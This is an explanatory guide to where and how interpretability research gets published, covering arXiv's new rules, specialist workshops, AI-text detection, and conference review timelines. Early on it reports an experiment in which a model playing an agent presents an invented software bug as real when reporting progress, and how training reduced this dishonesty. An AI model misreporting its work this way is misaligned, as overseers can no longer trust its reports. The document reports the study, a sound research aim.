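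A lab publishing on its own site has no submission deadline. The exchange with Dehaene and Naccache began in late May, and the paper came out in early July with new experiments that answered some of their questions. The lab could also publish a plain-language companion the same day, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). But few people will read a book-length paper closely, so a weak experiment deep inside it may go unnoticed.

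### The conflict of interest

Distill struggled to keep authors and editors separate. On Anthropic's thread, both belong to the company that sells Claude, the model many of the papers describe. Anthropic benefits if people think it understands Claude well. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the workspace paper warns that its lens is not enough to monitor a model for dangerous plans. But readers cannot see which drafts Anthropic decided not to publish, or why.

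Private models make independent checking harder. The workspace paper's training experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 and tasks from Anthropic's own training environments. The researchers stopped the model partway through a task, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on a model-written answer. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model played an agent that had invented a software bug and now had to report its progress. Training reduced its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invention as real. Blocking 176 directions associated with ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement seemed to depend on them.

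This is one of the paper's most interesting results, but an outsider without Haiku's weights cannot repeat it exactly. Someone could try the same procedure on an open model, but a failure might only mean that the models differ, which may also be why Nanda's replications failed. The lens is much easier to test. Nanda's group used 25 prompts instead of a thousand, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains a small example on an open model step by step.

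Readers also tend to rely on the lab's reputation in place of review. The important work Anthropic's team has already produced is a good reason to read its next paper, but a much weaker reason to accept every claim in it. The lab-meeting label helps readers tell tentative notes from full papers, but it doesn't show how thoroughly anyone checked the full papers.

### What a smaller group can copy

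A small group can publish on its own site with mostly free tools, such as Distill's open-source template and GitHub Pages, where Ha's group hosted its articles. It can label preliminary work, name an editor, provide a citation and publish its critics' comments in full. It can also make its work easier to replicate than Anthropic's by using open models and releasing all its code. Groups that also want outside review can send interactive articles to VISxAI, a workshop that Distill recommended, or to ICLR's blog post track.

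Distill's editors concluded that the main obstacles to more articles like theirs were the work involved and the need for a rare combination of scientific and design skill, not the lack of a journal. A small group may do better with one useful interactive figure than with an article built around such figures.

Anthropic also has an audience that another site can't copy. It can expect other researchers to read a new paper, and sometimes to replicate it before publication. In April 2024 its interpretability team had 17 people, out of perhaps 50 full-time positions in the whole field by its own estimate. Its researchers could find a knowledgeable reader among their colleagues, whereas an independent researcher may have to persuade a stranger to read their work.

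## Putting a preprint on arXiv

arXiv gives a paper by an unknown independent researcher the same kind of page as one by Anthropic. It began in 1991, when the physicist Paul Ginsparg automated an email list for new string theory papers. It now holds more than three million articles, and in July 2026 it left Cornell University to become an independent nonprofit. arXiv doesn't peer-review papers, but since late 2025 it has made posting them much harder.

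### What the moderators check

Each submission goes to volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in the subject. Moderators usually glance at the title and abstract, and often know the people involved, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). An established author's next paper normally passes unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look. Moderators put a smaller share of papers on hold, for instance because they belong in another category or contain something odd.

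arXiv's written standards require a paper to be relevant, self-contained, properly referenced and fairly neutral in tone. Moderators can decline papers that lack originality or significance or still need a lot of revision, as well as course projects and research proposals. They judge quality quickly, without rerunning experiments or checking whether disabling an attention head shows what the paper claims. A mistaken account of how a model works will therefore be accepted if the paper looks like competent research.

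Authors learn little from a rejection because moderators don't give feedback. Authors can appeal, but arXiv may require a journal to accept the paper first, and it warns them to expect closer scrutiny of later submissions.

### Categories and announcements

The author chooses a category, which moderators can change. Most interpretability papers fit cs.LG (machine learning) or cs.CL (computation and language). A commenter on LessWrong warned against putting technical deep learning work only in cs.AI (artificial intelligence) and suggested cs.CY (computers and society) for conceptual pieces. A paper cross-listed in a second category also goes out in that category's mailings.

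arXiv announces new papers at 20:00 US Eastern time from Sunday to Thursday. The cutoff is 14:00 on weekdays, according to arXiv's *Availability of submissions*. A paper that arrives just before Tuesday's cutoff can be public six hours later, but one that just misses Thursday's or Friday's has to wait 78 hours, even if no moderator holds it. arXiv assigns the identifier, which begins with the year and month, only when it announces the paper, and never back-dates it. An author who wants to link to the preprint from a forum post therefore can't prepare the link in advance.

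### What the author gains

The arXiv identifier and DOI give other researchers something stable to cite. The paper's page keeps a dated history of its versions, so readers can see when the authors made a claim and whether they later changed it. Authors can post corrections, but arXiv considers removing a paper only if the submitter had no legal right to post it.

Google Scholar indexes arXiv papers and counts their citations. arXiv emails new titles to subscribers, and many paper feeds draw on the same listings. A forum post mainly reaches people who already visit the forum, but these services also reach researchers who have never heard of it. Some journals also expect a preprint, and the new Alignment Journal requires one.

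### The case for converting forum posts

A 2022 LessWrong post argued that many posts there and on the Alignment Forum could easily be on arXiv as well. Researchers outside the alignment community would be more likely to find the work, build on it and perhaps send useful criticism. Citations would then attract more readers and more citations. A conference paper would bring even more of these benefits but take significantly more work. Submitting to arXiv could be as easy as turning the post into a PDF, and would take less than an hour if everything went well. According to the post, most LessWrong posts should stay where they were, and arXiv would mainly help those meant for a wider audience.

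Commenters soon gave reasons to doubt the one-hour estimate. Nanda printed the post on the modular addition network to PDF and submitted it, and arXiv rejected it as a "blog post". Someone replied that Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently liked the content, which suggested that the formatting was the problem. But arXiv also rejected a version typeset in LaTeX, the system most machine learning papers use. Nanda later developed the work into a full paper with coauthors, which arXiv accepted. Another researcher hired someone to turn a series of posts on brain-like AI into a PDF. arXiv rejected it without explanation, and the researcher put it on OSF, a general research repository.

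The most careful record of how long it takes to turn a post into a preprint is for a conceptual post about agent foundations, the theoretical study of how ideal agents reason and act. Its author guessed that writing the post took less than 20 hours, not counting most of the reading and thinking. The conversion took 89 logged hours. A coauthor spent perhaps another 20 to 60, and was surprised that the total was closer to 150.

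That figure overstates the work needed to put a post on arXiv. The coauthor thought much of the time had gone into valuable additions such as more text, better figures and proper citations. In their view, only the more scholarly style and the struggles with LaTeX margins and diagrams had added nothing of substance. An author whose post already contains complete experiments and references would have far less to do. Someone with 28 papers on arXiv reported that submitting a finished one generally took under 15 minutes.

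The benefits also varied. The same coauthor had helped to turn a post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it, into a paper. This took about 100 hours beyond the original post and its discussion. The paper had 7 citations in its first year and 50 more since. Google had found no citations for two newer conversions, including the one on agent foundations. Three papers from someone who favours converting posts are weak evidence about the average, but they suggest that being on arXiv doesn't bring citations by itself.

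One commenter proposed that work that took less than 300 hours probably shouldn't go on arXiv, and warned that a first research project usually won't be good enough. The agent foundations paper seems to have taken less time than that, at least not counting the earlier reading, and arXiv accepted it. So the threshold was too strict as a prediction of what moderators would allow, though it may have been about right as advice on which posts are worth converting.

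### What AI writing tools change

All these hour counts are from before ChatGPT. A language model can now convert a post to LaTeX, write the code for its diagrams and make its tone more formal in minutes. Those tasks were most of what the coauthor considered wasted effort. In an extreme case reported by 闻 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the human-computer interaction researcher Raphael Wimmer took 54 seconds to write a paper about an experiment that had never taken place, using an AI tool called Prism.

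The valuable part of the work also takes less effort now, but the saving is smaller. A model can find related papers or draft a missing section, but somebody still has to read those papers and decide whether the section is right. arXiv requires authors to report significant use of such tools and holds every listed author responsible for everything in the paper, however it was written. Converting a complete empirical post probably now takes days at most, spent mainly on checking. A short conceptual post may still need weeks of thought before it becomes a good paper.

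Everyone else's papers also became easier to write, including the bad ones. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv in its early years depended on professional researchers who knew their colleagues would notice if they posted rubbish. This deters people with a reputation to protect much more than it deters someone who can generate papers in bulk, so arXiv has added four new restrictions in a year.

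### Peer review first for surveys and position papers

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Authors have to supply documentation of the review, and review at a workshop generally isn't enough. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and regarded the change mainly as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

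The rule doesn't affect most interpretability results, because ordinary research papers can still be posted before review. It affects surveys of the field more. Sharkey and colleagues posted their long survey of open problems in January 2025. Under the present rule, they would have to wait until a journal or conference accepted it, and parts of it might be out of date by then. An argument about priorities, such as the DeepMind team's case for pragmatic interpretability, would also need acceptance elsewhere before arXiv considered it.

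Moderators also have to decide what counts as a position paper. This is most awkward for researchers who do conceptual work, because a new theoretical argument can look like an opinion, especially to someone who reads only the abstract.

Authors who mainly want a citable version can get a DOI from another repository. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the rule by offering Stanford authors an immediate DOI for their surveys and position papers. People without a university affiliation can use an open repository such as Zenodo or OSF. However, posting to these repositories doesn't reach the people who find papers through arXiv's daily listings.

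### Endorsement for new authors

On 21 January 2026, arXiv stopped letting people make a first submission with only an institutional email address. First-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, but people who have already posted in the same section don't (Jones, 2026). Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who held a senior role at arXiv, said the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions.

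To get an endorsement, the author starts a submission, receives a six-character code and sends it to a qualified endorser. An endorser must have written a certain number of papers in the area, submitted between three months and five years earlier. A link on each paper's abstract page shows which of its authors qualify. arXiv recommends asking someone the author knows personally, and considers it inappropriate to email many potential endorsers at once. The endorser doesn't have to check the results, only that the paper suits the field and that its author knows the basics. Moderators can still reject an endorsed paper.

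The formal change is small for unaffiliated interpretability researchers, who often needed an endorser anyway because they had no university email address. The rule mostly puts students and academics who are new to arXiv in the same position. But this means more people need endorsers, and established authors have good reason to be warier of requests from strangers. Researchers who have been through a mentoring programme can ask their mentor, but those who learned the subject alone may have nobody to ask.

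*Open Letter* (2026), which an independent researcher posted on Zenodo, argues that the endorsement system puts some groups at a structural disadvantage. The researcher had proposed that arXiv provisionally hold papers that lack an endorsement and have its own staff review them. After the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions", though this is only one side's account of the exchange. The proposal would have helped good papers whose authors can't find an endorser, which arXiv currently has no way to accept, but it would also have added work for moderators who were already overloaded.

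### Bans for unchecked AI output

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model had written. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue has to accept each of their papers before arXiv will take it. Dietterich, in an explanation carried by the site techyes, gave examples of such evidence: references to papers that don't exist, a chatbot's offer to revise its summary, or a note to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers. A moderator documents the problem, a section chair has to confirm it, and the author can appeal.

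CERN Courier (2026) called this a "one-strike rule", and Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts approved of it but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The high threshold protects honest authors when a moderator merely suspects that their prose is artificial. It also makes the rule better at catching carelessness than fraud, because a made-up experiment with real references would not meet the threshold.

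The penalty would hurt an unaffiliated researcher more than most. A professor under this restriction can keep publishing at conferences, and employers and colleagues will still know their work. For an independent researcher, arXiv may be the only academic channel that doesn't involve months of review. Authors can reduce the risk by opening every reference before submitting, including those a coauthor added.

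### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit only two new papers per calendar month, across all arXiv categories. The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, not to the coauthors, and arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines. Rejected papers count towards the two, but papers that the submitter deletes before announcement don't. Revisions don't count either, though after the fifth version an author can replace a paper only once a week. A separate limit of three active submissions at a time, in force since 2024, still applies.

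*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's reasons for the cap. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which is growth of roughly 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. Before AI tools, there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, and moderators could deal individually with the few who far exceeded it. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out a reasonable rate for current conditions.

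Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, gave a similar account in a statement that Gault (2026) quoted. He said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay other authors' papers by days or weeks.

Avasthi (2026) replied that if a few authors cause the trouble, arXiv should restrict those authors. A paper mill, a business that produces fake papers for sale, can get around the cap by rotating its submitters, but a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters, will run into it. Avasthi would prefer that arXiv use software to check whether a paper's statistics follow from its data, and handle papers faster if they are linked to their code, raw data and version history. Interpretability researchers who work on open models could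 easily supply most of that. But arXiv would have to build and test such a system first, and the cap is meant to give it time to do so.

Avasthi also objected to arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope", arguing that preprint servers exist partly so that researchers can share a single figure, a negative result or an analysis that led nowhere. Much useful interpretability work is of this kind. Most of DeepMind's snippets and Anthropic's monthly notes would have been too thin for arXiv even before the cap, and authors now have another reason not to submit such work, because each attempt uses half of the monthly allowance. If Nanda's two rejections had come in the same month under this rule, Nanda could not have submitted a third time that month.

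Few interpretability researchers finish more than two papers a month, so the cap will seldom affect someone who works alone, but it is more likely to affect mentors. A newcomer without an endorsement can ask an established coauthor to submit their joint paper, but this now uses one of the coauthor's two submissions for the month. If four teams with the same mentor finish at once at the end of a training programme, two of them will have to wait or find someone else to submit their papers.

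The cap hasn't yet reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,152 submissions in October, the cap's first month, which was about 4% more than September's record. One month of data can't show what would have happened without the cap, and the total would hardly fall if most of the growth came from people who submit one or two papers each. In that case arXiv would need to change how it screens papers, because limiting the most prolific authors would remove little of the screening work.

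## Specialist workshops

arXiv's moderators judge whether a submission looks like competent research. A workshop has people in the same field read the paper, and it gives an answer within weeks. The main one for this field is the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which has met three times: at ICML in 2024, at NeurIPS in 2025 and at ICML again in 2026.

### From call to meeting

ICML (2026) announced its workshops on 6 April, and the organisers sent out their call for papers two days later. Authors had until 8 May to submit, and a month is enough to write up an experiment that has already worked. The organisers promised decisions by 12 June, and the workshop met in Seoul four weeks after that, on one of the two days that ICML reserves for workshops after the main conference. The whole process took about three months, with only nine weeks between the deadline and the presentations.

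The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) took short papers of up to 4 pages and long papers of up to 8, while the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) raised the limit for long papers to 9. In 2024 authors could add unlimited references and appendices, but the organisers told reviewers they needn't read them. The evidence for the main claim therefore has to fit in the body of the paper. Four pages are about right for one observation and the two or three experiments that support it.

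The 2026 call covered new methods and tools, applications, evaluations and theory, at any stage of completion. The more detailed 2024 call listed several kinds of work that are hard to place elsewhere: rigorous negative results, software, datasets, coding tutorials, clear explanations of badly explained ideas, and position pieces. It also included the question of where interpretability beats simpler tools such as linear probes "in a fair comparison". Almost a year later, DeepMind's team published disappointing results on that question for sparse autoencoders. Reviewers in 2024 scored papers on originality, technical strength and relevance, which probably put tutorials at a disadvantage.

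The workshop has loosened its rules on overlap with other venues since its first edition. In 2024 it refused papers already accepted by a conference or journal, but in 2026 it invited papers from ICML's main track and papers under review at NeurIPS. This makes the programme better for the audience, but half-finished projects now compete for space with work that has already passed full review.

Authors submit through OpenReview, a website that many machine learning conferences use to manage reviewing. In 2024 the organisers warned that OpenReview could take up to two weeks to approve an account for someone without an institutional email address. An independent researcher who waits until deadline day to register may miss the deadline.

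### What an accepted author gets

Most accepted authors get a poster and an audience that already understands the topic. The 2024 programme had two hour-long poster sessions, an hour of longer talks, two half-hour sessions of short "spotlight" talks, a panel and three invited speakers. Five papers won prizes, with $1,750 shared among the top three. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that over 600 people attended in 2025. They planned the 2026 programme partly around the dispute between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability, which DeepMind's posts had intensified a few months earlier.

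The workshop is non-archival, so accepted authors still have to post their paper somewhere permanent, usually arXiv. Attending in person also costs money. In 2024, attendees had to register for ICML's workshop days, but not for the main conference.

Room size limits how many posters a workshop can show in person, and in 2026 the venue had space for roughly 200 of the workshop's posters. The chairs did not want to reject good papers for lack of space, so they accepted more as virtual posters. Authors with virtual posters can say that the workshop accepted their paper, but they miss the in-person conversations about it, which are much of the reason for going.

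### Growth from 143 to 801 submissions

The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The last two editions were only seven months apart, so the workshop is growing much faster than arXiv.

The 2026 programme chairs read hundreds of the abstracts themselves. Although they are specialists in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. Reviewers complained about spending time on papers that seemed to have taken their authors very little effort. The chairs therefore examined the data from all three editions to see what had changed.

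Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (around 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (nearly 200), which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase in submissions. The share of papers whose first author had another first-author paper in the same edition rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six papers.

The chairs attribute much of the growth to the expansion of AI research, particularly in this young subfield. They think AI writing tools probably also contributed a lot, but they did not try to separate the two effects. Many newcomers to interpretability work alone, so a solo paper is not suspicious in itself, but six solo papers submitted at once by the same person are harder to explain without a language model.

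Before review, the chairs ran two automated checks, one for abstracts that seemed heavily AI-written and one for references to papers that do not exist. A chair read every flagged paper and rejected it only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the invented references were egregious. The chairs desk-rejected 59 of the 801 papers, about 7%.

### What the detector measures

For the abstracts, and later for the full text of papers and reviews, the chairs used Pangram, the same detection software that LessWrong uses. They followed a procedure that NeurIPS (2026) had worked out for its position paper track. Pangram divides a document into $n$ windows of about 250 to 350 words and gives each window a probability $p_i$ of containing AI-generated text. It flags the windows above 0.75, and the document's score is the share that it flags:

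$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[p_i>0.75]$$

A score of 100% means Pangram found signs of AI text in every window. The paper may still contain a lot of human writing, because Pangram flags a window even if only some of its text is AI-written.

According to *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026), Pangram trains its detector on human texts and two kinds of AI imitation. For one, a language model reads a human text and writes a new one on the same topic. For the other, it edits parts of the original. The company says the detector wrongly flags human texts as AI-written 0.0041% of the time and misses 0.34% of AI text.

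NeurIPS's chairs ran their own tests before relying on Pangram. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability, published before ChatGPT existed, scored 50% or more. The chairs also had GPT-5.5 change ten 100-word passages from such papers in different ways. Pangram flagged the passages that the model had written from a one-sentence plan, but not those that the model had proofread, restructured or translated. When the model had completed a passage, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20% or less of it.

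Those results are reassuring about false accusations, though ten passages is a very small sample. Window size mattered much more. With the usual windows, 42.7% of NeurIPS's position papers scored at least 90%, but only 12.7% did with windows of about 100 words. Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but miss more of it. With them, three of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored below 90%. So a claim such as "a third of papers are mostly AI-written" depends heavily on the window size, which most readers will never see.

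Ronacher, a programmer, adds that people who use a language model as a writing assistant often find that Pangram calls their posts entirely AI-generated, even though the posts don't feel that way to them. This seems inconsistent with the NeurIPS tests because people mean different things by assistance. Someone who sketches an argument and lets a model phrase it may consider the result their own writing, but NeurIPS's rules for position papers count a passage that a model wrote from a one-sentence plan as AI-written.

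The detector also measures only style, as the workshop's chairs point out. It could give a score of 100% to a paper on careful experiments if a model wrote the text, and it would give zero to invented results that someone wrote up without a model.

### How AI-written papers fared

Over 90% of the papers chosen for spotlight talks had fewer than a quarter of their text windows flagged as AI-written. The share of flagged text rose with each lower tier and was highest among rejected and desk-rejected papers. Heavily AI-written papers had a much lower acceptance rate than papers that read as human-written. Single-author papers, and papers by people with several first-author submissions, also contained more AI text than average.

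This doesn't show that the prose caused the rejections. Part of the pattern arises because the chairs had used Pangram to pick candidates for desk rejection. But that could affect at most 59 papers, and it can't explain why spotlight papers differ from ordinary accepted ones. Authors who let a model do the writing may also let it do the thinking, in which case reviewers would be right to mark them down whatever the style. Some reviewers may also dislike the style and stop reading charitably. Either way, an author with a sound result has good reason to rewrite a model's draft.

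The workshop was lenient compared with NeurIPS's position paper track, which requires people to do substantially all the writing. That track's chairs desk-rejected 178 of 969 papers, mostly for high AI-detector scores, alone or with other warning signs, and required documentation of how another 123 were written. They argued that AI writing adds little to a paper that consists of argument, and leaves reviewers to check whether the text matches what its authors meant. An interpretability paper also contains experiments, which can be worth reading about even if the prose is clumsy. But the workshop's chairs had to read every flagged paper, and that will get harder if submissions keep doubling.

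### AI-written reviews

Pangram classified almost every review from 2024 as human-written. By 2026 it flagged at least one window of text as AI-written in half of the reviews, and it flagged 17% of reviews in full. These scores are rough because reviews are short, often only a few windows long.

The chairs then compared how AI-written and human-written reviews rated heavily AI-written papers, leaving out any paper or review that the detector could not classify confidently. The average recommendation was 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human ones. The AI-written reviews may have happened to cover better papers, so the chairs also compared scores within each of the 24 heavily AI-written papers that had at least one review of each kind. There, the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average, and they were also higher on all four component ratings.

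With only 24 papers, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The comparison is also between different reviewers of the same paper, so the cause is unclear. Language models may favour prose like their own, or people who hand a review to a chatbot may be less inclined to reject a paper. Either way, if one of a paper's three reviews is 1.38 points too generous, its average rises by almost half a point. Human reviewers and area chairs still seem to have outweighed this in 2026, given how few heavily AI-written papers were accepted, but that would be harder if AI wrote most of the reviews.

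The chairs' main proposal is to publish authors' names on every submission after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does. Authors might then take more care over what they submit. The chairs had some direct evidence that people mind being seen, since nearly all authors declined when asked for permission to print the most AI-like abstracts as examples. But a public list of rejections would also put off cautious beginners with tentative results, whom a workshop that welcomes work at any stage needs. The chairs also suggested publishing the results of automated checks beside each paper. These would need a good deal of explanation because the scores change so much with the window size.

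### Two acceptance rates

People have publicly given the 2026 acceptance rate as 25% and as 44%, and both can be right. The roughly 200 papers accepted for in-person presentation are 25% of the 801 submissions. A rate of 44% means about 350 papers, which fits if it also counts virtual posters, of which there would be about 150. Excluding desk rejections, the rates are 27% and 47%. An author who quotes any of these rates should say which papers it counts.

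The size of the room largely determined the workshop's 25% acceptance rate in 2026, so the similar rate at ICML's main track doesn't show that the two are equally selective. In 2024 the workshop accepted 93 of 143 papers, or 65%, and nothing suggests that its standards rose enough in two years to explain the drop. The workshop also receives weaker submissions. Authors lose little if it rejects their paper, so people send early drafts, and in 2026 a good many sent text they had barely read. A low acceptance rate is easier to reach with these submissions than with papers polished for a main conference. ICML had already accepted some of the strongest entries, so the two programmes overlap.

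Reviewing is lighter too. For the 2025 edition, the organisers invited anyone who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to review, so reviewers know the subject but vary in how much reviewing experience they have. Acceptance is evidence that a few such people found the work worth discussing, but much weaker evidence that they would have found a mistake in the code.

### BlackboxNLP

BlackboxNLP is the older workshop by almost six years. It first met in November 2018 (Wiegreffe, 2024), and its ninth edition was held in Budapest on 29 October 2026 (BlackboxNLP, 2026). It is held alongside EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), so it mainly draws people from that field, which has its own history with interpretability.

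BlackboxNLP covers more than mechanistic work. Its *Call for Papers* (2026) includes reverse engineering, along with tests of what linguistic properties a model's representations capture, studies of how models behave on artificial languages, and methods borrowed from psychology and neuroscience. An author who has found an attention head that tracks grammatical number could submit to BlackboxNLP or to a mechanistic interpretability workshop, and would probably get more questions about the grammar at BlackboxNLP.

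The larger difference is that BlackboxNLP is archival. Full papers can be up to 8 pages long and must report completed, unpublished work. Accepted ones appear in the ACL Anthology, the permanent collection of computational linguistics papers. This gives a small result a lasting, citable record, which the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop doesn't offer, but authors can't then publish the same result at another archival venue. While BlackboxNLP is reviewing a paper, authors may also submit it to another venue if that venue agrees, and they may post it on arXiv at any time.

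Authors who want to remain free to publish elsewhere can submit a 2-page extended abstract on unfinished or already published work. These abstracts don't appear in the proceedings and needn't be anonymous.

In 2026 BlackboxNLP also opened a special track for papers of up to 6 pages that reproduce established results. The organisers were responding to evidence that popular analysis methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They asked for random baselines, effect sizes and tests on new models and datasets, and acknowledged that such work is "typically challenging to publish". This may be the best venue in the field for replications, because its reviewers are expected to welcome them.

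BlackboxNLP's calendar is slower than ICML's. Direct submissions were due on 17 July and reproducibility papers on 30 July, and decisions came on 8 September, according to BlackboxNLP (2026). Until 28 August, authors could also submit a paper already reviewed through ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service that computational linguistics conferences share. A paper with decent reviews that just missed a main conference can therefore reach the workshop without being reviewed again.

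### Smaller workshops

Several smaller meetings suit particular kinds of results. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop (2025), held at ICML, called for work that applies interpretability, for example to reducing hallucinations or to healthcare, and for comparisons with alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. It also invited papers arguing that usefulness is the wrong goal. The workshop was non-archival and took papers of 4 or 8 pages. Reviewing was double-blind, with no rebuttal phase. Papers already accepted to ICML's main track received only a quick check for relevance. The workshop's natural audience includes people who build systems and want to know whether interpretability can help them.

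The *1st Workshop on the Interplay of Model Behavior and Model Internals*, also from 2025, had a "lessons learned" track for negative or inconclusive experiments and a "flash" track for early ideas, both with a 4-page limit. Few venues invite failed experiments this explicitly.

CVPR, the main computer vision conference, has a workshop for interpretability work on images. Its organisers argued in Manifund's *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision* that the field's move towards language models had left a gap in the understanding of vision models. CVF's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025) lists papers with page numbers in the conference's published workshop proceedings. So workshops at machine learning conferences can be archival or not, and authors should check before submitting work that might later become a full paper.

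### Should interpretability have its own conference?

If submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop doubled twice more, they would reach about 3,200, close to the number ICLR received in 2022. The programme chairs note that the workshop would then be the size of a small conference. It might make sense to turn it into a conference at that point.

The best argument for a separate conference is that workshop organisers can't promise their community a meeting every year, because the host conference decides each time whether to accept them. NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid workshop proposals this year and accepted 102, weighing the balance between research areas as well as the quality of each proposal. One of the accepted workshops, *Interpretability as a Science*, meets in Sydney this month and is about putting the study of language models on rigorous foundations. An independent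 conference could also book a larger room, give authors time to reply to reviews, and publish proceedings in which replications and negative results count as full papers.

A workshop, however, can draw attendees from its host conference. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno argued for the 2026 edition by saying that anyone who has trained a neural network has probably wondered how it works. Many of those people will go to a workshop at a conference they are already attending, but few would travel to a separate one. The founders of the 2024 edition worried that industry and academic researchers were working separately, with different notation and terms. A conference for only one of those groups could separate them further. A new conference would also carry little weight with hiring committees for several years, and if it were archival, authors would have to choose between publishing a paper there or at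 NeurIPS.

A new conference would not bring new reviewers either. At three reviews each, 3,200 papers need 9,600 reviews from much the same people, and half of their reviews already show some sign of AI writing. The need for a conference is also smaller than the number of submissions suggests. If the 44% figure is right, about 350 of the 801 papers in 2026 were good enough to present, and a two-day workshop with a bigger room could handle that many. The lack of a permanent record also has a simpler fix than a new conference. BlackboxNLP already lets authors choose between an archival paper and a non-archival abstract at the same meeting.

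## Main conference tracks and journals

Most employers value a paper in the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR more than a workshop paper, but getting one accepted can take more than a year. The conferences' deadlines are a few months apart, so authors can usually submit a rejected paper to the next one. Authors can submit to journals at any time, and some journals are more open to work that conference reviewers consider unexciting.

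### From January to December

Suppose a team finished a paper about a new kind of attention head in January 2026. To submit it to ICML, they had to send the abstract and complete list of authors by 23 January and the paper by 28 January. The main text could be up to 8 pages, with unlimited appendices. According to AiScholar's *ICML 2026*, reviewers had until 12 March. Authors saw the reviews on 24 March and had to reply by 30 March. Six days is enough for a small extra experiment, but probably not for repeating the whole study on a larger model. An area chair, who oversees the review of a batch of papers, then weighed the reviews and the reply. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* describes a batch of 16 papers. Authors got their decisions on 30 April.

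If ICML accepted the paper, the team could present it in Seoul in July. For the first time, authors could also publish in the proceedings without going to the meeting, as long as one of them registered to attend online. That helps independent researchers who can't afford the trip. It may also have reduced crowding at ICML (2026), which had 20,456 people on site and sold out for the first time. ICML also publishes the original version of each accepted paper with its reviews and the authors' replies, so readers can see what the reviewers objected to.

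If ICML rejected the paper, the team had six days until the NeurIPS deadline on 6 May. They could fix problems reviewers had found in the writing, but would have struggled to fix problems with the evidence. NeurIPS scheduled reviews for 29 May to 25 June, and emergency reviews to replace missing ones for early July. Area chairs then had until 22 July to write an initial assessment, a pilot step that NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes as a way to guide authors before they reply. Decisions followed on 24 September.

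A team that NeurIPS also rejected had one day left before ICLR's paper deadline. Abstracts were due a week earlier, on 18 September, so careful authors registered one before they heard from NeurIPS. They could withdraw it without leaving a record until the paper was due. ICLR released its reviews on 5 November and gave authors until 18 November to discuss them. During the discussion, authors can upload a revised paper with an extra page for new results, which makes ICLR the most forgiving of the three for a paper that lacks one experiment.

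| Conference | Paper due | Decision | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 92 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 141 |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 82 |
| ICML 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 101 |

The unlucky team has been submitting the same result for ten months and is waiting for ICLR's decision on 16 December. If ICLR also rejects the paper, the team can submit to ICML again by 22 January.

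The review process sometimes breaks down. During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. ICLR (2026) received reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion, and some reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The chairs froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the authors' replies, and brought in new area chairs to judge how each discussion would probably have ended. Authors who had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score now needed their argument to convince the new area chair too.

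### Acceptance rates and the expected wait

ICML received 24,661 main-track submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,552 (26.6%), according to its official fact sheet. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026*, which announces a spotlight for a paper on an interpretability method, instead lists 23,918 submissions. A copy of Wikipedia's article *International Conference on Machine Learning* pairs that lower total with 6,352 acceptances. It is unclear why the counts differ, but the acceptance rate is the same for both.

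The other two conferences are about as selective. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions that year, or 24.5%. ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 for its 2026 meeting, or 27.4%. But authors withdrew 5,042 of those submissions, presumably often because of poor reviews. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision. The 27.4% rate is the better guide for someone deciding whether to submit, and the 39% rate is better for someone with decent reviews who is deciding whether to continue.

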